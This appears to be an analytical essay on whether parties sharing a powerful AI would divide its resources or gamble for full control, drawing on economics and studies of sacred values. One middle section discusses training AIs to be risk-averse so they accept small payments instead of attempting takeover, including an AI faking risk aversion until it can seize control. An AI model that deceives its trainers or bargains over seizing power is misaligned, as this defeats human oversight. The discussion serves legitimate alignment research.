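MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would become generous once great wealth had satisfied their other wants. They estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. Selfish wants can also have linear returns to resources. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to their own image. So the low rate of giving is a reason to doubt that wealth makes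 people altruistic, but it doesn't show that their returns keep diminishing.

A rough guess by MacAskill and Moorhouse implies that about one person in ten would have roughly linear preferences when people bargain over the future. They think that if one person in *N* held a particular altruistic view with linear returns, such people would make up about ten in *N* of everyone with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If *N* is 1,000, for example, one person in a thousand holds the view, and so does one in a hundred of those with linear preferences.

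If two principals were drawn at random from such a population, both would have linear preferences about 1% of the time, just one would about 18% of the time, and neither would about 81% of the time. When just one does, a deal that both prefer to the lottery is still possible. But the guess is not based on data, and very rich or powerful principals may be more likely than others to have linear preferences. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI could lead more people to adopt linear views.

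### States, companies and movements

No one seems to have collected estimates for states like those for individuals. Fearon's theory of war assumes that states are either risk-averse or risk-neutral. He doubts that many leaders have been natural gamblers, with Hitler as a possible exception, but this is a judgement about history, not a measurement.

One reason to expect diminishing returns is that a government may inherit its citizens' preferences. Suppose that it divides *R* equally among *n* citizens and adds up their utilities, and that they all have the same γ, which isn't exactly 1. Its total is then

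*n* × *u*(*R*/*n*) = *n*^γ × *u*(*R*)

Since *n*^γ is fixed, the government has the same γ as its citizens, unless it uses extra resources to create more citizens at the same standard of living. The total then rises in proportion to resources. Today's governments can't do that quickly, but a state that valued digital minds might. Many states also care about their rank among rivals, which growth can't raise for all of them at once.

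A company's attitude to risk may differ from that of the people who work there. Thornley and MacAskill mention in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* that most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own wealth, but their bosses want them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money and design the traders' pay to encourage this. Shareholders also have reason to want companies to take risks, because someone with small stakes in hundreds of companies loses little when one fails. This doesn't apply to a lottery over an AI that could dominate the whole economy, because the shareholders' other investments might lose their value along with the losing company. So a company that is nearly risk-neutral about launching a product could be much more cautious about such a lottery.

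Whether a movement has diminishing returns to resources depends on its aims. A movement that wants to save a particular forest or revive a language can finish its work, after which further resources are worth little to it. But one that wants as many believers or happy minds as possible can always use more. Forethought warns that the returns to ideological aims may diminish slowly or not at all. A movement's current behaviour is a poor guide to whether its returns diminish, because even a movement with linear returns has urgent projects to fund while it is small.

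### Training an AI to settle for little

An AI with aims of its own could be a party to a deal too, if its developers offered it resources in return for not trying to seize control. In Forethought's June 2026 proposal, Thornley and MacAskill recommend that AI companies deliberately train their systems to have diminishing returns, as a safeguard in case the systems' aims turn out to be wrong. The target is the utility function

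*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α determines how fast returns diminish. With an α of 0.01, an even chance of $100 is worth about $38 to the AI. On the scale used for people, its γ is α × *w*, so it has a γ of 1 at $100 and 10,000 at $1 million.

The earlier figure of $394 follows from the formula when α is 0.01. Since the AI's utility never goes above 1, a 50 percent chance of seizing unlimited resources is worth at most 0.5 to it if failure leaves it with nothing. If it believes there is a 51 percent chance that humans will pay it *x* dollars to cooperate, it prefers to cooperate when

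0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)) > 0.5

which means that *x* must be more than 100 × ln(51), or about $393. An offer of $394 is therefore enough. If the AI were 90 percent sure of payment, about $81 would do. If it thought payment was less likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough.

Thornley and MacAskill calculate that $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 percent a year. The exact value of α matters little. With an α of one-millionth, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but an offer of about $3.94 million is still enough in the same situation. But if α is too high, the AI is so risk-averse that it would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394.

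This makes the AI very easy to satisfy, but there are several reasons to doubt that a deal with it would work. A very powerful AI might be almost certain it could take over, and then no offer could be credible enough. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect less powerful systems to come first, and those could be paid to help make later systems safe.

A clever AI might also decide that it is foolish to prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe, and abandon its risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference seems unwise, but they see no contradiction that would lead the AI to give it up, since the AI still maximizes expected utility. With this utility function, an AI that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects all of them together. With some other utility functions, an agent could refuse one favourable bet but accept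 a long series of them.

Others might bribe such an AI as cheaply as its developers could. The reply is that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If the AI thinks its developers are 51 percent likely to pay $394 and an outsider is only 50 percent likely to pay anything, the outsider can't win however much it offers. This works only if the developers are more trustworthy, so they would need a record of keeping their promises.

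An AI that fears every loss might also be useless for ambitious work. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources, and that it could be paid to take risks with other people's, as hedge fund traders are. They are less confident about catastrophes. If the AI cares about human welfare for its own sake, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the risk of disaster. They therefore advise against giving an AI with this kind of risk aversion the aim of maximizing welfare.

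The most serious doubt is whether training on small gambles would affect an AI's behaviour when it could take over the world. An AI that already had ambitious aims might fake risk aversion until it could take over. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it is capable of such deception, but nobody can safely test this by giving an AI a real opportunity to take over.

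Experiments with hypothetical gambles are moderately encouraging. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose cautiously when the stakes were low. According to Thornley and MacAskill, the model's caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, gave four models a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to behave as if the description were always present. Google's two Gemma models learned to behave almost as they did with the description present. Alibaba's two Qwen models learned less on the standard test but did better when the researchers changed the form of the questions. Their best versions then made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent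 of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained on questions like those in the standard test. As side effects, the larger Gemma model became too cautious whenever a gamble was close to the point of indifference, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards. Thornley is a co-author of both studies, so independent tests would be valuable.

### How today's models treat risk

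Language models not trained this way are much closer to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens (an imaginary currency) and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as equivalent to 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 to 9.29 and GPT-5.6 to 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on the researchers' scale. They attribute this to newer models increasingly just calculating the average payoff and choosing whichever option is higher. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, however, was often strongly risk-averse in realistic scenarios.

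In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues found that higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. They used gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. The table shows how far below the average each model valued the gamble. The last column gives the γ at which a person would value the $10 million gamble as the model did, if the prize were all the money that person had.

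| Model | Discount at $10 | Discount at $10 million | Equivalent γ at $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0.6 |

At high stakes, these models are about as risk-averse as the corrected estimates from economics suggest people are, though GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat less so. They are far from Thornley and MacAskill's target. An AI with an α of 0.01 would discount the $10 gamble by only about 1 percent but the $10 million gamble by almost 50 percent. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at every level.

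Some of this caution may be a by-product of safety training. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse.

An AI that acts for several principals has to judge how they feel about risk, and models do this differently. In tests by Mikaelson and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 valued the 20-token gamble at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.98 when choosing for a human, while GPT-5.6 made no distinction. A shared AI could recommend a compromise that its principals would reject if it overestimates their caution, or miss one that they would all welcome if it treats everyone as risk-neutral.

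All the gambles in these experiments had even odds, whereas an attempt to seize control might be very unlikely or almost certain to succeed. The researchers also couldn't separate a model's attitude to risk from the value it places on money, and they warn that its answers about imaginary lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own.

### How far diminishing returns extend

Diminishing returns are most likely for people who want resources mainly for themselves and their families. The evidence is good for ordinary incomes and suggestive up to about $10 million a person. A government that serves a fixed population probably has diminishing returns over the same range per citizen. Principals with bounded moral views should also prefer a guaranteed share if the total is far above the level at which their views are nearly satisfied. That level could be anything from a small part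 of the solar system to many galaxies.

Nobody has direct evidence of whether principals would have diminishing returns to shares of an economy thousands of times larger than today's. Most people might still be content with a small share, but the few who controlled the AI could be wealthy enough to value additional resources almost linearly. In that case, a guaranteed minimum for each principal would be easy to justify, but dividing everything above it would need a justification other than diminishing returns, such as differences in which resources each principal wants. Today's AI systems wouldn't reliably settle for a small payment either, unless the kind of training that Thornley and MacAskill propose worked at stakes too high to test.

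## Values that gain little from partial success: total, positional and sacred aims

A principal can have steeply diminishing returns to resources and still refuse to share an AI. It may want something it can get only by winning completely, or only by being ahead of a rival. It may also think that some things should never be bargained over. Real movements and governments often combine these attitudes, but each weakens the case for compromise for a different reason.

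### A premium for winning everything

Some aims are total, as when a movement wants its faith to have no rivals anywhere or wants a rule to bind everyone without exception. A partial share is worth something to such a principal, but the last step to complete victory is worth much more than an earlier step of the same size.

Suppose that a share *s* of the resources is worth √*s* to a principal, and that having everything is worth a premium *v* on top. If two such principals have even odds, their options are worth this much to each:

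even split: √½ ≈ 0.71

coin flip: ½ × (1 + *v*) + ½ × 0 = (1 + *v*)/2

The coin flip is better once *v* is above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If *v* is so large that only complete victory matters, the principal in effect has a threshold value with a minimum of 100 percent.

A premium of 0.41 is more extreme than it looks. Suppose a principal with this premium already has 99 percent of everything for certain, which is worth 0.995 to it. It would stake all of that to get the last 1 percent if its chance of success were above about 70 percent. Few governments have behaved like this, though some conquerors have.

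How large a premium on total victory it takes to make a party prefer the lottery depends on how fast its returns diminish. In Moorhouse's race between the United States and China, where both have logarithmic utility, the premium would have to be about 85 percent of the value of winning. If returns are linear, any premium is enough. Very rich principals with nearly linear returns could therefore prefer the lottery because of a mild taste for total victory that would not change the choice of principals whose returns diminish faster.

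Whether both principals prefer a division to the draw also depends on the odds. The second column of the table gives the premium above which the favourite prefers the draw to a share proportional to its odds. The third gives the largest premium that both principals can have while some other division is still better than the draw for both.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite rejects a proportional share above | No division satisfies both above |
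|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A likely winner needs only a small premium to prefer the lottery, because it risks little by gambling. There is more room for compromise if only one of two evenly matched principals has a total aim. A principal with a premium of 0.6 would need at least 64 percent of the resources to give up a coin flip, while an ordinary rival with square-root utility would need only 25 percent, which leaves 11 percent to divide between them.

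Some principals want everything only because they fear what a surviving rival might do. If their safety were guaranteed, they would no longer place extra value on getting everything. Drexler claims in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that defences can be stable even when resources are very unequal, so one side's wealth need not threaten the other's security. The article doesn't work out this claim and says the topic needs more research.

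Other principals care about a rule and don't particularly want to own everything. Suppose each of two movements gets √*s* from a share *s* of the resources, plus *v* if its own rule holds everywhere, including on the other's territory. They could divide the resources evenly and draw lots only for the rule. The shared AI would then enforce the winning rule on both halves.

draw for full control: ½ × (1 + *v*) = 0.5 + *v*/2

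even split, with a draw for the rule: 0.71 + *v*/2

The second arrangement is better by 0.21 however large *v* is. It still contains a gamble, so it isn't strictly a compromise, but the loser keeps half of the resources. If the movements feel strongly about different rules, they may not need a draw, because each can let the other's rule hold everywhere.

### Being ahead of somebody else

Economists call an aim *positional* if it concerns a party's standing relative to others. Suppose two governments divide 100 units, and each values only its lead over the other, in proportion to the lead's size. An even split gives neither a lead. A fair coin flip for everything puts each government either 100 units ahead or 100 behind, for an average lead of 0. Both governments are therefore indifferent between the compromise and the lottery. The same holds at other odds. A government with a 70 percent chance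 of winning everything is 40 units ahead on average, and a 70–30 split in its favor puts it 40 units ahead for certain.

Now suppose each party cares only about who is ahead, not by how much, and rates a tie halfway between winning and losing. At even odds, a tie and a coin flip are again equally good. At odds of 70 to 30, the favourite would refuse a tie because it prefers a 70% chance of winning. Any other division leaves one side certain to be behind, and that side would refuse it, so no division satisfies both.

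A dislike of falling behind restores the gain from compromise. If each unit behind hurts twice as much as a unit ahead pleases, the coin flip is worth

½ × 100 − ½ × 200 = −50

while the tie is still worth 0. At odds of 70 to 30, the proportional split is worth 40 to the favourite and −80 to the other government, compared with 10 and −110 under the lottery, so both prefer the split. But if being ahead pleases twice as much as being behind hurts, the coin flip is worth 50 and both would rather gamble.

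Most principals presumably care about how much they have as well as about rank. Suppose each values a share *s* at √*s*, plus 1 if its share is the larger. At odds of 70 to 30, a lottery over full control is worth 1.40 to the favourite and 0.60 to the other. A lottery that decides only who gets 51 percent and who gets 49 is better for both, worth 1.41 to the favourite and 1.00 to the other, because it still settles who comes first but leaves the loser with almost half.

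In the best-known survey of how much people care about rank, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) asked students and staff at a Harvard school to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half of the income they could have had in order to be ahead.

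Neither of these worlds has equal incomes, although an equal division is the obvious compromise between two rivals. The dollar gap is also smaller in the first world, at $25,000 instead of $100,000. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, repeated the survey with an extra option designed to separate a taste for status from a taste for equality. Most participants preferred equality, and Celse concluded that the original finding came from the design of the questions. People who prefer equality have an additional reason to choose an even split over a coin flip.

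A larger study suggests that both tastes exist. For *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,934 Americans for five experiments, two of them about income. In those two, participants chose between imaginary situations that differed in their own income, the average income in the country and what other people thought they earned. In one, the researchers tried to discourage flattering answers by paying participants for predicting what most others would choose, on the assumption that people project their own preferences onto others. On average, participants in that experiment would give up 0.164 percent of their income to make the average income of others 1 percent lower. Some would instead have paid to make others richer, perhaps because rich neighbours support better public services.

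This estimate can be put into a simple formula. Suppose a party's utility is the logarithm of its own resources minus *k* times the logarithm of its rival's, so that *k* is 0.164 for the average participant. In Moorhouse's race, the winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Using logarithms to base 10,

even odds in the race: ½ × 4 + ½ × (−4*k*) = 2 × (1 − *k*)

5,000 units each: 3.70 × (1 − *k*)

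The party does better with the even split if *k* is below 1. If *k* is 1, the party cares only about the ratio of its wealth to its rival's, and both options are worth 0. If *k* is above 1, it would pay more than 1 percent of its own wealth to destroy 1 percent of its rival's, and it would prefer the race. The survey average is far below 1. But the survey covered incomes between $10,000 and $60,000 and a comparison with the whole country, which is a far milder rivalry than one between two states that each fear domination by the other.

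Bottan and colleagues also found that participants would give up 0.259 percent of their income to have others believe it was 1 percent higher. The private satisfaction of being ahead mattered at most about a fifth as much as being seen to be ahead. If governments are similar, this may help negotiators, because each country's public can believe that its own side got the better of the deal, even though the two countries can't both be ahead.

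Drexler offers growth as an answer to positional aims. If everyone becomes vastly richer, large differences in wealth can continue while even the poorest live very well. In the formula above, a thousandfold increase for both sides raises each party's utility by 3 × (1 − *k*), or about 2.5 with the survey's *k*. The increase adds nothing for a party with a *k* of 1, and Drexler claims only that growth helps "to some degree".

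He makes an exception for people who value power over others, because more resources can't give every side power over the rest. If mutual independence is worth 0 to each side, dominating is worth *w*, and being dominated costs *l*, then a fair coin flip for control is worth (*w* − *l*)/2 to each. Both sides prefer independence if being dominated would hurt them more than dominating would benefit them, which is surely true of most people. A leader for whom the reverse is true would prefer a fair lottery over control of a powerful AI, because it offers a chance to dominate that a compromise would have to rule out.

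### Offers that make things worse

A principal may also hold something sacred. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. They call an exchange of a sacred value for a secular one, such as a life for money, a *taboo trade-off*. A choice between two sacred values, such as one life or another, is a *tragic trade-off*.

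In one of their experiments, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, Robert can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he has one liver and must choose which of two dying boys receives it. Readers of the taboo version were much angrier if Robert spent the money on the hospital instead of Johnny. They were also angrier if he had thought about it for a long time, even if he then saved Johnny. In the tragic version, readers judged him more kindly if he had thought for a long time.

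| Average outrage, from 1 to 7 | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a life | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One life or another | 4.37 | 3.18 |

A leader who considers a cash offer for something sacred can therefore lose support before deciding whether to accept it. The taboo also depends on the audience. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling votes, organs and adoption rights. Such trades outraged the socialists, liberals and conservatives among them but hardly bothered the libertarians.

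These participants were American students or readers of invented stories. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied people with a real stake in a conflict: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The researchers classed people as "moral absolutists" if they rejected any trade over the disputed issue, however great the benefit to their people. About 46 percent of the settlers were absolutists about land, 54 percent of the students about Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and around 80 percent of the refugees about the right of return.

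Each participant read one hypothetical peace deal. A third saw the basic deal, a third saw it with a material benefit added, and a third saw it with a symbolic concession by the other side. The table gives one set of deals for each group.

| Group | Basic deal | Material benefit | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and a Palestinian state takes its place. Israel admits no refugees. | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
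| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right to return and get a state in the West Bank and Gaza | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
| Students | Palestinians get a state but give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

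The symbolic concessions were meant to change nothing in practice. For example, the settlers' basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so the Palestinians would be giving up a claim they could not act on under that deal.

Settlers and students who were not absolutists showed less anger and less support for violence when the deal included a material benefit, as an economist would expect. Absolutists in all three groups showed more of both, even when the benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free of attacks by the other side. Symbolic concessions cut the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust roughly in half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers by three-quarters. These concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

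The results are striking, but the deals were hypothetical, and people who are less angry at a deal may still reject it. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) extended the test to 1,997 Iranians recruited online. In the basic deal, both Iran and Israel gave up their nuclear energy programmes. Other versions added $40 billion for Iran or the threat of further sanctions if Iran refused. Fourteen percent of those asked about energy said that Iran shouldn't stop its programme, however great the benefits. Among them, adding either the money or the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected from other Iranians.

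When the researchers asked other participants about nuclear weapons, 13 percent gave the same absolute answer, but money and threats did not backfire. That group contained only 75 absolutists, and the difference between the two issues was not statistically significant. So the study doesn't show when money and threats will backfire with people who profess an absolute value. Three of its authors had also worked on the 2007 experiments. Independent replications would be stronger evidence, but none is well known.

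### How firm the absolutes are

One reply, which Tomasik gives, is that people can exchange sacred things for other sacred things, so compromise with people who hold things sacred needs more than one currency. The experiments with settlers and refugees support the view that such exchanges are possible, and so do remarks by leaders that Ginges and colleagues quote. In 2006 Ghazi Hamad of Hamas said that talks about the right of return could follow if Israel apologized for 1948. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it recognized Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

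Principals who share an AI could make similar exchanges. Suppose one country can't bear an AI that mocks its religion and another can't bear one that denies a massacre of its people. A payment would insult either country, but each could accept the other's rule in exchange for its own. The exchange is impossible if the two demands conflict, as they would if the second country regarded the freedom to mock religion as sacred.

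A second reply is that people will compromise on many of the values they call absolute. Tetlock and colleagues themselves point out that a community's members may not choose in line with the sacred values it declares. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody describes it as routine or tragic. For example, a hospital manager who declines to spend a million dollars on saving one child can say that the money will save other children, which presents the choice as one between lives rather than between money and a life.

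Social pressure can sway people too. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, a small study of supporters of an Al Qaeda associate, participants rated their willingness to fight and die for various values and then learned that their peers were less willing. Their own ratings then fell about as much for sacred values as for others, though they were also outraged at their peers.

Other evidence suggests that some absolute commitments are sincere. In *What Sustains Wars* (2025), the anthropologist Scott Atran, a co-author of the Israeli–Palestinian and Iranian studies, describes tests with real money. In one, researchers offered to pay participants to write "I don't believe in God" anonymously on a piece of paper and then burn it. People who refuse such an offer are doing more than trying to impress others.

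Atran calls people "devoted actors" if they hold a value sacred and also feel inseparable from a group that shares it. A survey in Gaza after 15 months of war found that about a fifth of the population were devoted actors. In a 2025 survey of Taiwanese reservists, emergency workers and others whom an invasion would involve directly, the figure was 49 percent. When the most devoted fighters in Iraq had to choose between a value and comrades who had abandoned it, they chose the value. If a leader of devoted actors signed a compromise, they might all soon stop following that leader.

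But sacred values often leave room for a partition. The Taiwanese in the survey hold democracy sacred and feel bound to Taiwan. An agreement that left Taiwan democratic could satisfy them completely, whatever happened elsewhere. A sacred value blocks a division of control only if the other side wants the same thing, or if the value has to hold everywhere.

### Refusing to trade and choosing to gamble

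A principal that won't give up a sacred claim at any price may still prefer a compromise to a lottery. Suppose it cares only about the chance that the claim survives intact, and counts any concession on it as a total loss. A settlement that gives up part of the claim is then worth 0, however much money comes with it, and a lottery with even odds is worth 0.5. A settlement that keeps the claim whole and makes concessions on other matters is worth 1, so the lottery is best only when no such settlement exists.

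Even then, the principal may refuse the draw. Someone who agrees to toss a coin for Jerusalem agrees in advance to give it up if they lose the toss. A principal who objects to consenting to the loss has the same objection to the lottery as to a treaty. Such a principal might turn down a fair draw and go to war with a 40 percent chance of winning, because losing a war doesn't require its consent. Expected utility theory can describe this choice only by treating a surrendered city and a conquered one as different outcomes.

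Evidence that people would kill or die for a value also doesn't show that they would prefer a lottery to a compromise. A man who would risk his life for Jerusalem may be unwilling to risk losing the city in a lottery.

The standard measure of sacredness does not help either. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* explains that some researchers ask only whether a person would give up the value for material benefits. A direct test would offer three options: a settlement that gives up part of what each side holds sacred, a binding draw for all of it at stated odds, and no agreement. If absolutists chose the draw more often than other people did, and kept choosing it as their odds got worse, that would show that sacred values favour the lottery. The experiments with settlers, Palestinians and Iranians compared one deal with another. Neither they nor any other well-known study included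 a draw.

The closest example in Atran's essay is the British War Cabinet's decision to fight on in late May 1940. The government expected to rescue no more than 50,000 soldiers from Dunkirk, and 22 divisions needed new training and equipment. Lord Halifax, a member of the Cabinet, favoured negotiations, and according to Atran, Hitler was offering Britain better terms than France got. Atran attributes the decision mainly to a shared identity and values that Britain would not give up for anything. He also mentions the rival explanation that Britain had no reason to think Germany would keep a bargain. If that is right, Britain might have accepted a settlement it could trust, but it would have had no more reason to expect Hitler to honour the result of a coin toss than a treaty.

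## Caring about what others do with their shares

Even if land, computing time or galaxies can be divided perfectly, a partition can fail because of what the owners do with their shares. One principal may keep animals in cages, run digital minds that suffer, burn books that another considers holy, or oppress its own people. The others may be horrified even though they keep their full shares. The proof for compromise assumed that each principal cares only about its own share. A weaker assumption is enough, and a small model shows how much principals can care about each other's shares before the proof fails.

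### A model of harm

Suppose that two principals, A and B, divide everything between them, and that A's utility is

*v*(A's share) − *h*(B's share)

Here *v* is the value A gets from its own share, and *h* is the harm A suffers from what B does. Both are 0 when the share is 0. An even split is then worth *v*(½) − *h*(½) to A, and a fair coin flip for everything is worth ½*v*(1) − ½*h*(1). A prefers the split if

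*v*(½) − ½*v*(1) > *h*(½) − ½*h*(1)

The left side is the gain from diminishing returns, about 0.21 with square-root utility. The right side is how much more harm A expects if B is guaranteed half than if B has an even chance of getting everything.

If harm is proportional to B's share, *h*(½) is exactly half of *h*(1), so the right side is 0 and the original argument still holds, however much A hates what B does. Under the lottery, B might do it everywhere or not at all, so the average amount is the same as under the compromise.

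The important factor is therefore how the harm grows with B's share. In the table, A has square-root utility and always suffers a harm of 0.8 if B controls everything.

| How the harm grows | Harm when B has half | Even split | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly at first (0.8 × *s*²) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| In proportion (0.8 × *s*) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Quickly at first (0.8 × √*s*) | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
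| All at once, with B's first unit | 0.80 | −0.09 | 0.10 |

The third row is a case of *h* = *c* × √*s*. The split is worth 0.71 × (1 − *c*) and the coin flip is worth 0.5 × (1 − *c*). When *c* is above 1, the split is worse than the coin flip, and both have negative value. If B feels the same way about A, both would do better leaving the resources unused.

The last row is more troubling for compromise, because the split loses to the coin flip once the harm exceeds 0.41, at which point the coin flip still has positive value. A premium on total victory had the same limit, because someone who can't bear the slightest trace of a rival's practice in effect places a special value on the last unit of control.

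Which row fits depends on the objection and on B's priorities. A person who worries about each caged hen minds two farms twice as much as one, so the harm is proportional, while a believer may find one public desecration nearly as bad as a hundred. If cruelty is B's top priority, B will use its first resources for it. If it is a pastime that B turns to only after housing and feeding everyone, a half share may leave little for it, and the split looks better than it would if A didn't care at all. Nobody seems to have measured how the harm to A grows with B's share for real principals.

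### Lewd, Prude and the book

A partition gives each principal a private sphere, which is an old liberal ideal. The economist Amartya Sen showed that this ideal can conflict with what everybody wants. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) begins with harmless examples. If you prefer pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like yours white, and you should be free to sleep on your back or your belly whatever a "nosey" majority thinks. He then proves that no rule for making social choices can guarantee, whatever people prefer, both that at least two people each have the final say on some personal matter and that the group never chooses an option when everyone prefers another.

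Sen's own example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to have to read it, the second is for Lewd alone to read it, and the last is for nobody to read it.

If each person decides only about their own reading, Prude leaves the book unread and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead. Sen's argument requires only these rankings, but invented utilities allow a comparison with the lottery.

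| Outcome | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1 | 0 |
| Prude reads it | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lewd reads it, because each decides for themselves | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fair lottery over control | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With these numbers, both people do worse with private spheres than with a coin flip whose winner decides who reads what. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) finds the same conflict when two people train a language model by judging its answers about whether a political party is fascist.

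One way out is a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. Both sign freely, so nobody loses a right, and both prefer the result to Lewd's reading it. But the bargain is strange, since Prude reads a disgusting book to deny Lewd the pleasure of reading it. Sen concluded that the rule of following unanimous preferences can be illiberal, and hoped people would learn to respect each other's personal choices.

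An outside judge could take this advice and ignore nosy preferences. The harm term would then disappear from the model, and the partition would beat the lottery again. Principals who are bargaining can't ignore these preferences, because each will accept or refuse a deal based on everything it cares about.

Not all concern for what happens in another party's share is nosy. Pink walls in B's share harm nobody, but if B's share contains minds that suffer, A is objecting on behalf of beings who have no share and no say in the compromise. Asking A to be tolerant is a poor answer to that objection.

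### Limits on use

The most direct remedy is to write limits into the shares. Suppose that A suffers the harm in the last row of the first table, and that B has square-root utility and doesn't mind what A does. B's half comes with a ban on the practice that harms A. If the ban lowers the value of B's share by a tenth, B gets 0.64 and A gets 0.71. Under the coin flip, B would expect 0.50 and A only 0.10. B would accept the ban as long as it lowered the share's value by less than about 29 percent, so this works well when the practice horrifies A but is only a convenience for B.

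Tomasik gives an example of a milder limit. A robotics company trains its robots with an algorithm that works extremely well but makes them suffer. Campaigners want to ban the algorithm. After a long fight, the legislature allows its use only when the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The robots suffer much less, and the company keeps the uses that matter most to it.

A limit does little if nobody can check that it is kept, and a partition makes checking harder because the restricted practice happens out of sight. Tomasik considers the extreme case of factions that settle different galaxies. The Virgo Supercluster is 110 million light-years across, so delegates could need 55 million years to reach a congress at its centre, and their decisions could take another 55 million years to travel back. If a faction in a distant galaxy destroyed the inspectors sent there, it is hard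 to see who could stop it. Tomasik suggests mixing the factions in every galaxy so that each can watch the others, or agreeing before departure on one package for all the probes to carry, though the second option would hardly be a partition.

On Earth, principals who share an AI can more easily enforce limits on how each of them uses their share, because the AI itself can do the enforcing. Two countries that each take half of the computers and run them separately will need inspectors.

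Limits can also go too far. Forethought gives the example that most rich countries ban MDMA and psychedelic drugs, though these drugs arguably do society little harm. If every principal adds whatever it mildly dislikes to the list of banned uses, the shares may be worth less than a chance at full control.

### Paying someone to stop

If B won't accept a ban, A can offer something in return. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as an exchange of goods or services between people with different moral views, after which each thinks that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In one example, Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, because it is slightly more convenient and he doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria is frustrated that he won't make such a small sacrifice, and he is similarly frustrated by how little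 she gives to the poor. They agree that she will donate 1 percent of her income if he becomes a vegetarian.

Tomasik applies the idea to computations that involve suffering, which he compares to pollution. Many factions may want to run them, while negative utilitarians, who give priority to reducing suffering, want them stopped. The two sides can bargain, as the economist Ronald Coase argued about ordinary pollution. The negative utilitarians could give up some of the stars and planets they would have controlled, and in return the other factions would switch to slightly less efficient algorithms that don't suffer.

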